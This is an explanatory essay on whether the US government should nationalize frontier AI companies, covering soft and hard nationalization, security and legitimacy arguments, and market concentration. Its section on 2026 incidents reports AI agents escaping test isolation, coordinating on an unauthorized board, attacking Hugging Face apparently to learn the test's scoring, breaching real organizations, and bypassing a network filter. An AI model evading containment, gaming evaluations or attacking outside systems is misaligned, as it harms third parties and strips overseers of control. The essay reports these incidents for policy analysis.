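# Government nationalization of advanced AI versus private control

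## What does it mean to nationalize AI?

Nationalization is the transfer of a private company, or its main assets, to state ownership. The United States has nationalized railways (Conrail, in 1976) and, for a time, most of General Motors (2009). Officials, researchers and commentators now argue over whether it should nationalize, or will end up nationalizing, the few companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence. The companies named most often are OpenAI, which makes the GPT models; Anthropic, which makes Claude and the more powerful Mythos and Fable; Google DeepMind; and Elon Musk's xAI. No government owns any of them. The dispute is also about how far a government can run such companies without buying or seizing anything.

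Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The boundary moves as models improve, so a rule for "frontier models" covers a changing set of products. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task, but journalists and politicians often use the word more loosely. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) applies it to any model that exceeds human-level intelligence. In October 2026, President Trump announced the creation of a body called the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). That body has set a deadline for the developers of today's models to hire outside safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). This loose usage matters because an argument for state control of a machine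 that could decide wars may be a poor argument for state control of a coding assistant.

Nationalization can be hard or soft. In hard nationalization, the government takes ownership of AI companies or their key assets, such as trained models or data centres. In soft nationalization, the companies stay in private ownership, but the government gains control over them through contracts, regulation, legal orders or minority stakes.

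Public argument tends to conflate public ownership of AI with central management of it. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) objects to the owners, arguing that a weapon of mass destruction cannot stay in the hands of oligarchs. Adam Thierer (2026), writing for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, treats central management and public ownership as a single bad idea in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. Kalash (2026) uses the term most broadly. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* argues that nationalization usually begins with equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on state contracts, export controls and national-security vetoes rather than a seizure, and that it has therefore already begun. Kalash may be right about how nationalization starts, but a definition that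 includes both subsidies and vetoes does little to identify who is in charge afterwards.

### Ownership, control rights and access

The question of who is in charge of AI involves separate questions about ownership, control rights and access. Owners get the profits and normally appoint the board. Control rights are the power to decide what models a company trains, who may use them, when they are released and for what purposes. Access is only the ability to use a model, which a person or an agency can have without any power over it. In an ordinary software firm the three come together, since the owners choose the managers, the managers make the decisions and paying customers get access, but a government can separate them.

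OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 is an example of government control without a change of ownership. Federal officials asked the company to hold the model back from general release. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which relays a report by The Information. Roughly 20 companies received access. Republic World's *OpenAI's New GPT-5.6 Models Are Here* recounts that OpenAI complied but publicly objected to this becoming standard practice. On 8 July, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* that the Commerce Department had cleared a wide release. For some weeks, OpenAI did not have the final say over who could use the model or when it would be released.

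An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 offers the government access to AI models without control over them, at least on paper. Its framework, summarized in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, lets developers choose to give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing, which would forbid an activity without prior government permission. Kalash recommends ownership without control, through small non-voting stakes held in a public fund separate from the ministries that regulate or buy AI. Conversely, the federal government can veto some corporate decisions at U.S. Steel through its "golden share", one of the holdings in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

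A government may be able to influence a company without owning shares in it or using legal power. When the chipmaker Nvidia reinstated its chief executive in November 2026, its board acknowledged that it had relied on "input from senior levels of the United States government", as quoted in Mollman's *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*. Companies other than the developer can also play a part. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites public reporting that Amazon's cloud division alerted US officials to a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 before the government restricted that model. Frontier developers rent much of their compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI, from a handful of cloud companies, so these companies may also have a say over release.

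### Many levers in place of a takeover

The phrase "soft nationalization" entered this debate in 2024 as a reply to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. He had predicted that the US government would gather frontier research into one state programme like the Manhattan Project. The researchers who proposed the phrase accepted most of his premises, including that private American companies led the field, that the technology would matter for national security, and that the government would intervene, but they rejected his prediction of a single state programme.

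They argued that a takeover would remove the competition that had produced the American lead. It would also be very hard to carry out. Several frontier developers are part of corporations worth more than a trillion dollars each, and are too integrated with the rest of the business for officials to separate them cleanly. Shareholders would fight the attempt in the courts and in Congress. The main argument, though, was that the government would not need a takeover. Officials want particular things, such as protection against theft, a military edge, and denial of the technology to China, and a narrower measure could achieve each of these with fewer drawbacks.

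They set out thirteen groups of such measures, which they called levers, and arranged most of the groups from mild to severe. For example, the government might first ask a company for a list of its major customers, then require identity checks, then insist on approving important contracts, and finally make a state agency the only distributor. For compute, the measures range from reports on who has how many chips, through caps and permits, to public ownership of the data centres. For shares, they range from a minority stake of perhaps 10 to 25 per cent to a full buyout. Hard nationalization is therefore the most severe option on several scales, included as a last resort. In the most drastic of their illustrative scenarios, set in 2035, the government buys out a single biotechnology startup whose software makes bioweapons easy to design. It puts the rest of that research under bans and licences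 but leaves most of the AI industry private.

Events since then have matched the forecast fairly well. Officials approved customers for GPT-5.6, and the government took a minority stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel. The 2024 list included a federally controlled off switch, and a bill described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. The list also included licensing, and one bill that Hashim and colleagues describe would require a licence to release advanced models. But the match is less impressive than it looks, because a list that ranges from ordinary government contracts to full acquisition would have covered almost any intervention. The forecast did exclude an early merger of the leading developers into one state project,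 and none had taken place by December 2026.

One early objection, still unresolved, was that the word "nationalization" was being used too broadly. Most industries in the United States are subject to considerable regulation, and nobody calls them nationalized. Critics argued that a term covering routine inspections and one-off contracts would alarm people who would have accepted either, and the proposers conceded this. Control rights offer a reasonable place to draw the line. A company that must report test results can still decide what happens next, but one that must wait for approval of each customer cannot.

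The other objection was that cost, litigation and ideology would protect a normal industry from a takeover, but might not stop a government that believed superintelligence was close and dangerous. The proposers replied that political systems move slowly. They expected officials to spend some years trying lesser measures first, and thought the success or failure of those measures would decide whether anyone sought ownership. They also doubted that ownership would add much once a government controlled the uses of AI it cared about. The disagreement therefore depends on how frightened officials become and how quickly, which is hard to predict from the history of railways and carmakers.

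### Stages of control

A Cairo Review article on how the United States and China might each arrive at nationalization provides an order for the levers. It predicts that American control will grow by "staged escalation". The first two columns below follow that article, and the third applies the distinction between ownership and control rights.

| Stage | What the government does | What is left to the company |
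|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Requires reports on large compute clusters and incidents, evaluates models, sets security standards | All the main decisions, once it has reported |
| Conditional permission | Gates certain releases, restricts publication of model weights, limits some uses to trusted users, has a say over dangerous cyber and biological capabilities | What to build, and how to sell whatever the government allows |
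| Operational integration | Sponsors classified development, directs part of the company's capacity, sets priorities for chips and power, keeps selected models in secure facilities | The commercial business that remains |
| Hard nationalization | Takes ownership | Whatever the state chooses to delegate |

The first stage has been under way since 2023. That year, President Biden's executive order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defence, to require developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and information about their large compute clusters. According to The Cairo Review, the last stage becomes a serious option only if the earlier ones fail or a crisis intervenes. The article names four developments that could push Washington toward the later stages. A model might cross a widely recognized threshold,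 for instance in finding unknown software flaws or in biological engineering. Regulators might learn of a major training run too late. The armed forces might come to depend so heavily on frontier models that they demand guaranteed access and the right to override the developer. Finally, a rival might make an unexpected advance, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

The scheme is useful for sorting measures but doubtful as a sequence, because parts of three stages were present at once by mid-2026. The order of 2 June is a voluntary version of the first stage. The customer approvals for GPT-5.6, which came within the month, belong to the second. The same article mentions reports from early June that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, which is part of the third. A government can start one stage before finishing another, and an agency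 that finds a model useful may integrate it long before Congress has settled who may inspect it.

The Cairo Review article concludes that the United States is "not close to formal nationalization" but that soft nationalization has begun. It predicts an arrangement like the defence industry's, with private owners, public dependence, security clearances and government priority in a crisis. Hard nationalization has also appeared in a bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, which refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. The article interprets this as contingency planning, which seems right, since the phrase is only in a draft.

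China's leading AI companies are also largely private, but the state has so many other ways to control them, including model registration, data rules, cybersecurity reviews, procurement and the allocation of compute, that it has little need to seize them. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering". An outright takeover could also make the companies less valuable by driving away engineers and slowing their work. The article concludes that Beijing may be further from formal nationalization than many American analysts assume, and closer than Washington to control in practice. This is one analyst's interpretation, based largely on policy documents, but it is a useful reminder that share ownership alone is a poor measure of state power.

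### Timeline

Biden's executive order came in 2023, and Aschenbrenner's forecast and the soft-nationalization reply followed in 2024. The Trump administration announced its Intel stake in August 2025. Early in 2026 the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, and in April Anthropic limited Mythos to selected partners. In June Trump issued his executive order and Fable 5 was restricted. On 26 June GPT-5.6 entered limited preview and the government released Mythos to some American companies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). GPT-5.6 was cleared in July, the same month as the "kill switch" bill. In mid-September Senate negotiators were drafting a bill to let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), and that month the heads of the largest AI companies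 signed what AP describes as a voluntary accord with Trump. Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in October, and Ackerman's call for nationalization appeared on the 30th. In November Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Nvidia's board restored its chief executive after Trump lobbied it (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By 4 December, three proposals in Congress would give the government power to block dangerous models, by Hashim and colleagues' count, and the Super Intelligence Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors.

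## Why do some people want the government to control advanced AI?

People who want the state to control advanced AI disagree about what AI is. Some expect superintelligence within a few years and compare it to the atomic bomb. Others think the industry is a financial bubble around useful but ordinary software. Advocates of state control base their arguments on security, legitimacy, public purpose and safety, and these arguments have such different premises that evidence against one can support another.

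### Security and military command

Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of the security argument in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his June 2024 manuscript *Situational Awareness*. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, has the model without the cost of training it, so a spy could steal a superintelligence by copying its weights. He expects China to make this theft a top intelligence priority and doubts that a private company could prevent it. Adequate protection would require extreme vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, limits on their freedom to leave, work inside sealed facilities like those for classified material, and physical defence of the data centres. Only a government can provide some of this, and he thinks security alone is almost enough reason for government control.

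He also argues that the government should command superintelligence because of its military power. He predicts that it will probably have made the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and that a lead of a few months could decide a war. Democracies put elected governments in charge of their armed forces, and he sees no reason to exempt the most powerful weapon of all. He compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons. Private firms help make the components, but no firm may possess an assembled bomb. Courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders restrain the government's use of these weapons, and nobody proposes giving several companies their own arsenals as a better safeguard. He adds that the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time they were tested, presumably referring to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in 2023.

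His proposal is milder than the comparison with the bomb suggests. He writes that it need not be "literal nationalization". The companies might merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture with the cloud providers and the government, and deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. He suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials. Once the danger had passed, private companies would develop the civilian applications, as Boeing drew on its bomber work to build the 707 airliner. He says his main claim is a forecast, not a recommendation, but he also calls The Project the only sane option, which is plainly a recommendation.

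The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker when it comes to customers. Governments don't sell access to their warheads, but frontier developers sell access to their models, and a rival can learn a good deal from the answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of training their own models on the output of American ones in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies say the companies extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, over millions of requests. Anthropic found that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for this purpose, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations*. Securing the model weights would not have stopped them. The state would also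 have to decide who may use the model, which would involve it in running much of the business.

Reports since 2024 support Aschenbrenner's low opinion of company security. Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez in an interview that security staff at the major labs assume China has already got in and could take whatever it wanted. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3 on a five-level scale from the research institute RAND. Gupta explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that this level should deter criminals but may not stop a state. The rating is not very solid, because it came from two unnamed people and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed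 hackers*. Anthropic replied that RAND had no access to its systems.

The government's own security record doesn't make a strong case for giving it control either. Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) says US officials suspected hackers tied to China of breaching several federal agencies, including sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use. It adds that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, has lost staff to job cuts and has had no Senate-confirmed leader for nearly two years. A sealed facility would be harder to breach than an ordinary agency network. But *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which also assumes that foreign powers have penetrated the labs, warns that a national project using existing components could install Chinese surveillance or sabotage devices in its own data centres. Replacing those supply chains would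 take years.

The former officials in Gupta's account want measures short of a takeover. Brianna Rosen, formerly of the National Security Council, would give the companies classified threat assessments and expert help. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, would require them to do more. Such measures would be enough for a company whose models write code and answer questions. Government command is justified only if superintelligence is near and would decide wars. Kannegieter (2024) questioned the assumptions behind that timeline two months after the manuscript appeared. In May 2026, Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found that most of the technical forecasts it examined had come true or were on track, but that Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars and no coalition of democracies had formed. Some of the forecasts are not due until 2028 or later. Technical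 progress has made the premise about superintelligence more plausible than it was in 2024, but no model has come close to making an arsenal obsolete.

### Who gave the executives the right to decide?

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), Ackerman calls control of AI "a sovereignty question", meaning a question about who has the final say in a country. His argument applies even if AI never becomes superintelligent. He argues that a handful of owners, whom the public did not choose, are making decisions that could take away other people's jobs, freedom or lives. The public also cannot see enough of the laboratories' work to tell whether talk of extinction is sincere or a way to excite investors. Ackerman cites Evan Hubinger, who remains a senior researcher at Anthropic although he puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent.

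Ackerman also attacks a draft bill that Anthropic supports. By his account, it would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing $1 billion of damage. He describes this as permission to kill up to 50, which is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a release does not excuse harm below it. A better complaint would be that a company that creates the risk is helping to set how much of it everyone else must accept, though Congress would still have to vote on the bill.

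In *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, an earlier essay published in his newsletter Forever Wars in late 2025, Ackerman used the industry's own claims to argue against private control. Executives and White House advisers had said that AI was vital to national security, and Altman had compared its development to that of the atomic bomb. Ackerman argued that if they were right, AI was too important to leave to a few billionaires. His argument did not require him to believe the claims, and he plainly thought some of them were sales talk. He expected the government to get its chance when the bubble burst and the companies asked for public money. He argued that it could then use the Defense Production Act to impose terms close to confiscation, though he conceded that the act might not permit outright nationalization.

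Altman accepts part of this argument. In March 2026, while OpenAI was renegotiating its terms with the Pentagon, he said in answers to questions on X that a democratically elected government should take precedence over unelected companies. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports that he was terrified by the prospect of AI companies that "act like they have more power than the government." But he also promised that OpenAI would not carry out mass surveillance even if it became legal, because he considered it unconstitutional. He was therefore reserving the right, as an unelected executive, to refuse an elected government, though for a reason many people would applaud. At about the same time, he said it had long seemed to him that building AGI, or artificial general intelligence, might be better as a government project, but that this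 did not seem very likely on the current trajectory, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, a software company that sells to the armed forces, predicts nationalization but does not want it. In March he told a conference, in cruder terms, that an industry which threatened white-collar jobs and also sued the military should expect the state to take its technology (Fortune, 2026). By June he had been telling other technology executives for six months that "we're going to be nationalized", according to Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (2026). On 10 June he told CNBC that within two years people would ask why Senator Bernie Sanders had wanted only 50 per cent of the AI companies (The Next Web, *Palantir’s Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%*, 2026). He was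 urging his peers to be more disciplined, particularly about crediting AI for layoffs that had other causes. His warnings are evidence of a change in political mood, and Palantir has a lot to lose if that mood turns against defence technology.

Kalash thinks the non-voting public stake he recommends could ease the companies' legitimacy crisis, but it would not satisfy Ackerman, because it would give citizens some of the money and no part in the decisions. Ackerman's own remedy relies on the Defense Production Act, which gives its powers to the president. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, objected in June that nationalization would speed up a fusion of corporate and government power. Ackerman hopes a resurgent left will use the Act's powers, but the legitimacy argument requires whichever government is in office to answer to the public for its use of AI better than the executives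 do.

### AI as a public service

In August 2026, Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders proposed that the government take over frontier AI companies if they collapse. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* argues that frontier labs may never be profitable. A model costs a great deal to train and loses its value within months, when a newer one appears. The best models perform similarly, which holds prices down, and competitors only a few months behind give away open-weight models. If investors also conclude that the labs may never be profitable, the companies will collapse.

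Schneier and Sanders would divide each AI company in two. The research and product teams would become something like the national laboratories, overseen by Congress. The data centres would become a utility like water or electricity, with local or regional owners and regulated charges. Without shareholders, the labs could publish how their models work, train only on properly licensed data and refuse money from advertisers. They could also save energy by ending the rival training projects that companies run to impress investors. Under their plan, researchers would earn civil-service salaries, and executives and investors would get no generous payout.

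Aschenbrenner's proposal, The Project, would have the government seal frontier models off from the world because he expects them to become decisive weapons soon. Schneier and Sanders propose almost the opposite. They want the government to open models to the public, and they regard the pursuit of artificial general intelligence as fanciful. One public agency could not do both with the same model, so the two proposals do not form a single case for state control.

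The condition for Schneier and Sanders's plan has not been met. Lichtenberg reported in June that OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, but that Anthropic was heading for its first profitable quarter, with annualized revenue near $47 billion. The plan also has an internal tension, because if free models are only months behind, the public would lose little when a lab closed. Schneier and Sanders reply that the talented staff are worth keeping, yet they would cut the pay of the highest earners and let anyone who objects leave.

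State ownership can also suit AI companies' current owners. In September, Karp claimed that OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to welcome government involvement because they feared copyright lawsuits and needed financial stability to compete with open-weight rivals, according to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026). This is only his interpretation of their motives, but Altman has been open to some forms of public money. After his finance chief suggested in late 2025 that the government might guarantee loans for computing infrastructure, Altman wrote that governments could build and own it themselves and keep the gains, according to The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure*. By June 2026 he had privately proposed a government stake to administration officials, Lichtenberg reports. Schneier and Sanders rule out a rescue for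 shareholders, but Congress might approve one during a financial crisis.

The Five Star Movement, an Italian populist party, called in September for "state-run" AI to protect public institutions from large technology companies. The newspaper Il Foglio objected that the party had conflated state operation with national control over data and security, which private Italian or European companies could provide. A government can likewise buy much of what Schneier and Sanders want through contracts. Their plan is necessary only if the labs are worth more to the public than any investor or customer will pay, and if whoever bought them out of bankruptcy would let that value disappear.

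### Competition and the incidents of 2026

The safety argument is that competition pushes even careful companies to take risks. Suppose a lab sees an ambiguous sign that its next model may be hard to control. It could delay training for three months to investigate, but a competitor that ignores similar signs would then overtake it. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down, but would fall behind if it did so alone. Aschenbrenner argues that a single project could "spend some of our lead" on safety, and that regulation would be too slow once the situation was changing every week. Kokotajlo says the labs also avoid the security measures most likely to work, because they would fall behind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked in a September 2026 essay for state intervention to slow the race, though he did not ask for nationalization.

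Events that summer strengthened the argument. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, write that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported models that had evaded security controls and attacked outside websites. In the largest case, OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, could break into computers. From 11 to 13 July, agents from the test attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and found, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seem to have done so mainly to learn how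 the test's scoring worked.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. One of the models, Mythos 5, had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and asked an outside chatbot questions, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, by the Press Trust of India (2026).

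Government ownership alone would probably not have prevented these incidents. Anthropic's tests had the wrong settings, and OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate that its engineers had not blocked. A public laboratory would have to run similar tests, and a military one might run more. There is also a little direct evidence. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, broke out of a testing environment belonging to the UK government's AI Security Institute, although it did not try to breach other companies' websites.

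A sealed facility like the one Aschenbrenner describes might well have prevented the attack, since agents with no route to the internet cannot reach Hugging Face. But a company could isolate its tests in the same way, and a regulator could require it to. Ownership matters here only if companies would otherwise skip the precaution to save time, which is plausible, though none of these accounts establishes it. Secrecy might also make matters worse, since a classified project might have taken much longer than OpenAI did to disclose its role. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents had probably been responsible.

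Despite competition, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026). But a two-week pause after a public embarrassment is weak evidence that companies would accept a long one before any harm had occurred. A government project would also have a rival. Aschenbrenner's version would have to build AGI quickly and stay ahead of China, and its managers would face the same choice about whether to pause after an ambiguous warning. Since a single American project would remove commercial rivalry but not the rivalry with China, the safety case for nationalization depends on commercial rivalry being the more dangerous of the two.

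## Is private control of frontier AI a monopoly?

Opponents of nationalization rely on commercial rivalry to protect customers, while the safety argument treats the same rivalry as a danger. Customers can leave a company that overcharges them or hides a defect if another company offers an alternative. This protection fails in a monopoly, where one seller controls the market, and is weaker in an oligopoly, where a few sellers do. A developer of frontier models can also have several rivals and still depend on a single supplier, because the AI industry has several layers. Chip designers sell to cloud companies, which rent computing power to developers, which sell access to the people and firms that use the models in applications.

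### How concentrated are the developers?

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A market with one firm scores 100², or 10,000, and a market with ten equal firms scores 10 × 10², or 1,000. Squaring gives large firms more weight, so a market split 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent scores 5,200, while one split equally among four firms scores 2,500. The US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines class a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

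Market share usually means share of revenue, but frontier models at Google and Meta earn much of their money indirectly, through search and advertising. Share of compute is a workable substitute. The figures below come from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. They are estimates of how much compute five leading developers use, and they cover the period up to December 2025. One H100 equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. SpaceXAI is the current name of Musk's xAI.

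| Developer | Compute in use (millions of H100 equivalents) | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.743 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.583 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1.190 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.996 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.615 | 10.0% | 101 |
| Total | 6.127 | 100% | 2,219 |

An HHI of about 2,220 is well above the threshold and equivalent to a market of about 4.5 equal-sized firms. The estimates are rough, since DeepMind's true figure could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million and the calculation covers only five developers. If Chinese companies and smaller developers together used a tenth of all frontier compute, the index would fall to between 1,800 and 1,900, close to the threshold. A centralized project that replaced every developer would raise the index to 10,000. Concentration alone is therefore a poor argument for nationalization,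 unless a public monopolist would behave better than several private firms.

### Chips and clouds

Nvidia comes closest to a monopoly. Microsoft and Oracle rely mostly on its chips, according to an account of Epoch's ownership data on longform.social. Google is the main exception. Epoch AI found that it held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, largely in TPUs, which Google designs itself. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at roughly 800,000 chips, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. That is double the second quarter's output and more than all the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

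Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, so it depends less on Nvidia than most companies do. But two of the four also rent it data centres and own part of it. All four design chips but rely on the same Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, to make the advanced ones.

Cloud computing is an oligopoly. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. That share, the individual holdings listed on longform.social and a world total of around 20 million H100 equivalents together imply an HHI of very roughly 1,200 to 1,400. By that measure, the owners of compute are less concentrated than the developers who use it.

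Despite the lower score, an individual developer still depends on a few suppliers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Switching suppliers is slow because developers book capacity a year or more ahead and owe much of the contracted money whether or not they use the machines. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, an account of the prospectus Anthropic filed in October, lists commitments of at least $110 billion to Amazon, about $114.5 billion to Google and $44.9 billion to Microsoft over seven to ten years.

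Anthropic is trying to reduce this dependence. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company intends to set up its own data centres, which few others could afford to do. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once delivered, more than twice its annualised revenue in mid-2026. Commitments of that size keep out new competitors, but they could also ruin a company whose sales stopped growing.

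### Suppliers that are also investors and rivals

The HHI treats firms as independent, but AI companies are not. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, and that both companies and Microsoft sell it compute, resell Claude and compete with it. Google has committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, a direct competitor of Google's own DeepMind. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, rents data-centre capacity to both Anthropic and Google. Microsoft has reportedly invested about $13 billion in OpenAI.

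When two firms merge, the HHI rises by twice the product of their shares. If Google DeepMind and Anthropic acted as one company, the developers' HHI would rise by about 1,000 points, to roughly 3,200. This is an upper limit, because Google's investment has not given it control. Fortune (2026) reports that an April filing valued Amazon's stake at about $74 billion, but the stake consisted of convertible notes and nonvoting preferred stock. After the share sale, Anthropic's seven co-founders will jointly direct 50.1 per cent of the vote on key corporate matters, and an independent body will elect most of the board. The cloud companies' leverage over Anthropic therefore comes mainly from compute, which it cannot do without. Because the founders have control, rivals and customers may restrain the company more than its shareholders can.

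In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argues that these investments are circular. A cloud company buys shares in a developer, the developer spends the money on that company's cloud, and the spending helps to justify a higher valuation in the next round. An ordinary investor would press the developer to cut costs, but an investor that also sells the developer compute profits when it spends more. Grogan wrote this in March 2026, and customers have since become a much larger source of money. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion and its compute and infrastructure costs were $8.95 billion. In the first half of 2025, its compute costs were twice its revenue.

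### How long does a lead last?

A market can be concentrated and still competitive if the leader keeps changing. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, GPT-4 led for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. From February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, to the middle of 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks (The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*).

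Those figures count models, so they overstate how often the leading company changes. On Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, for example, o1 follows o1-mini and o3-pro follows o3, and all four are from OpenAI. Globaia later counted 12 changes between labs from GPT-4 up to a record score of 174, also using Epoch's data. The lead has therefore changed labs about once every three months since GPT-4 lost it, which is too often for any company to rely on staying ahead.

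Some changes of leader are too small to mean much. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 had passed GPT-5.5 Pro by a single point. Epoch recalculates old scores as new results come in, and its later table puts GPT-5.5 Pro back in front, 161.3 to 161.0. Fable 5's true score could be between 158 and 169. A near tie is as good for customers as a change of leader, since they lose little by switching.

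Open-weight models add another kind of competition, because a company cannot withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, since January 2026. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and 7 points. Four months was still its latest general figure in late November 2026, but its *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months as of October.

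The general figure may be too favourable to open models. Epoch AI warns that developers of open models seem to tune them more aggressively to benchmarks. On private benchmarks, whose questions developers have not seen, the lag has appeared almost twice as long. The frontier has also advanced by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that average pace 8 points would take nearly seven months. Still, a model half a year behind can do a great deal. Epoch found that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into working attacks on Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each.

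Much of this competition comes from China. Most of the leading open-weight models in Epoch's table are Chinese. However, every model to top the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average (Epoch AI). If Washington barred American firms from using Chinese models, the market would become more concentrated even if the technology stayed the same.

### Are models a commodity?

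If the best models are so similar, their makers may have little market power. In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, the economist Brad DeLong argues from a chart of ECI scores that if the top model's edge over the rest has really fallen from 26 to 6 per cent, the market is not winner-take-all. Percentages mean little on a scale that Epoch set arbitrarily, though the narrowing he describes fits the frequent changes of lead. Grogan goes further and says the era of the big model developers is over. He cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that matched OpenAI's o1 in early 2025 at a reported training cost of under $6 million.

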